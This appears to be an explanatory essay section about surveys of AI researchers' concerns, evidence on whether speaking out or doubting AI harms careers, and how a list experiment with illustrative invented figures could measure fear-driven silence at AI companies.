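The largest survey of AI researchers' wider opinions is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. In summer 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the questionnaire.

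Only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. They are probably right that most AI researchers worry more about other things, but the 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They put worries about control, superintelligence, human disempowerment and unspecified "safety" in separate categories. Adding these to existential risk gives as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one category. Someone who names job losses as their main worry may also think extinction fairly likely, as many researchers did in surveys that asked for a probability.

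Respondents in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) seemed to favour public debate in principle, and thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. But they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after researchers had developed the technology rather than while they were deciding what to build. Two thirds thought that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects on the world.

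The published results don't cover whether respondents had kept quiet about a concern or feared what would happen if they spoke. The sample is also poorly suited to that question, because 77% worked at universities or research organisations, while the best-documented disputes took place inside companies. The evidence on self-censorship at frontier AI companies comes from a few individuals, such as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, and their accounts can't show how common it is.

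Evidence on later careers is no better. The signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter whose later jobs are known mostly did well, but measuring how speaking out affected their careers would require comparing them with similar colleagues who stayed silent. At least for Americans, researchers could compare the pay of people who signed public letters with that of matched colleagues who didn't, using the same Census Bureau records as Akcigit and colleagues.

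### What doubting AI costs

Researchers who think AI's dangers or abilities are exaggerated might face career risks too. LeadDev's *AI skepticism is a quiet career killer* (2026) argues that software engineers who are skeptical of AI do. Sonu Kapoor, a consultant, said he had seen several colleagues moved to unglamorous older projects after they questioned whether AI was helping customers. He said enthusiasts got the prominent projects, which brought better bonuses. He had never known anyone to suffer direct or career-ending consequences, but he phrased his own public criticism carefully.

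Despite its headline, the article acknowledges that there is little data on whether scepticism harms careers. It cites a 56% wage premium for workers with AI skills and a rise in job advertisements requiring them. These figures show that employers pay for AI skills, but an engineer can be excellent at using AI tools and still dismiss talk of superintelligence.

LeadDev's examples also involve a different kind of doubt from that of someone like Arvind Narayanan, who says AI's effects will be profound but slow. A company has an obvious reason to dislike an engineer who says its new product doesn't work, but much less reason to dislike one who says the product won't kill anyone. The second kind of sceptic is more likely to have trouble at a nonprofit whose donors fear catastrophe, but nobody seems to have published even anecdotes about this on the scale of those about OpenAI. Sceptics passed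 over for a grant because of their views would often not know it.

O'Donovan and colleagues' results suggest that sceptics are common. Hype was the main worry of 5% of respondents, more than named existential risk, and the share was higher in companies (7%) than elsewhere (4%). People in companies were also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. So people with these opinions can evidently work in industry, but the survey can't show whether they voice them at work or get promoted as often as their colleagues.

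### How to measure silence

Employees who are afraid to criticise their company may also be afraid to say so in a survey. Social scientists use a *list experiment* to address this problem. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many are true of them, not which ones. A randomly chosen half see an extra, sensitive statement. Since the two halves are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

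Suppose a university surveys 2,000 employees of an AI company. Half get four harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year" and "I have visited another of the company's offices". The other half get the same four and a fifth: "In the past six months I kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Some months later the company dismisses a safety researcher, and the university repeats the survey with a new random sample of the same size. With invented results:

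| | Average with four statements | Average with five | Estimated share who kept quiet from fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | 1.80 | 1.92 | 12% |
| After the dismissal | 1.82 | 2.09 | 27% |

The estimated chilling effect is the increase from 12% to 27%, or 15 percentage points. The wording of the fifth statement matters because an employee who has no safety concerns, or who stayed silent out of laziness, should not count it.

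This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the increase is about 12 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 27. With only 200 people in each round, the margin would be almost 40 points and the result would be useless, so this method can't be used to study a single safety team. Even 2,000 replies would be more than the number of people across all the companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

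Once the half who saw only four statements had given their count, the university could also ask them directly whether the fifth was true of them. If 4% admitted to keeping quiet when the list experiment implied 27%, most of the employees who kept quiet would be hiding that even in an anonymous survey, which would itself be a sign of fear.

Events other than a dismissal could also raise the figure. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would give more people a safety concern to keep quiet about, even if nobody lost a job. Surveying a second company that had dismissed nobody, and subtracting its increase, would remove much of this effect. But it would widen the margin of error to about 18 points unless the university collected more replies.

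Timing is the hardest part, because the first round has to take place before a dismissal that nobody can predict. The university would therefore have to run the survey regularly, perhaps twice a year. It would also need to contact people who had left since the previous round. Otherwise, if the most frightened employees resigned, fear at the company would appear to have fallen.
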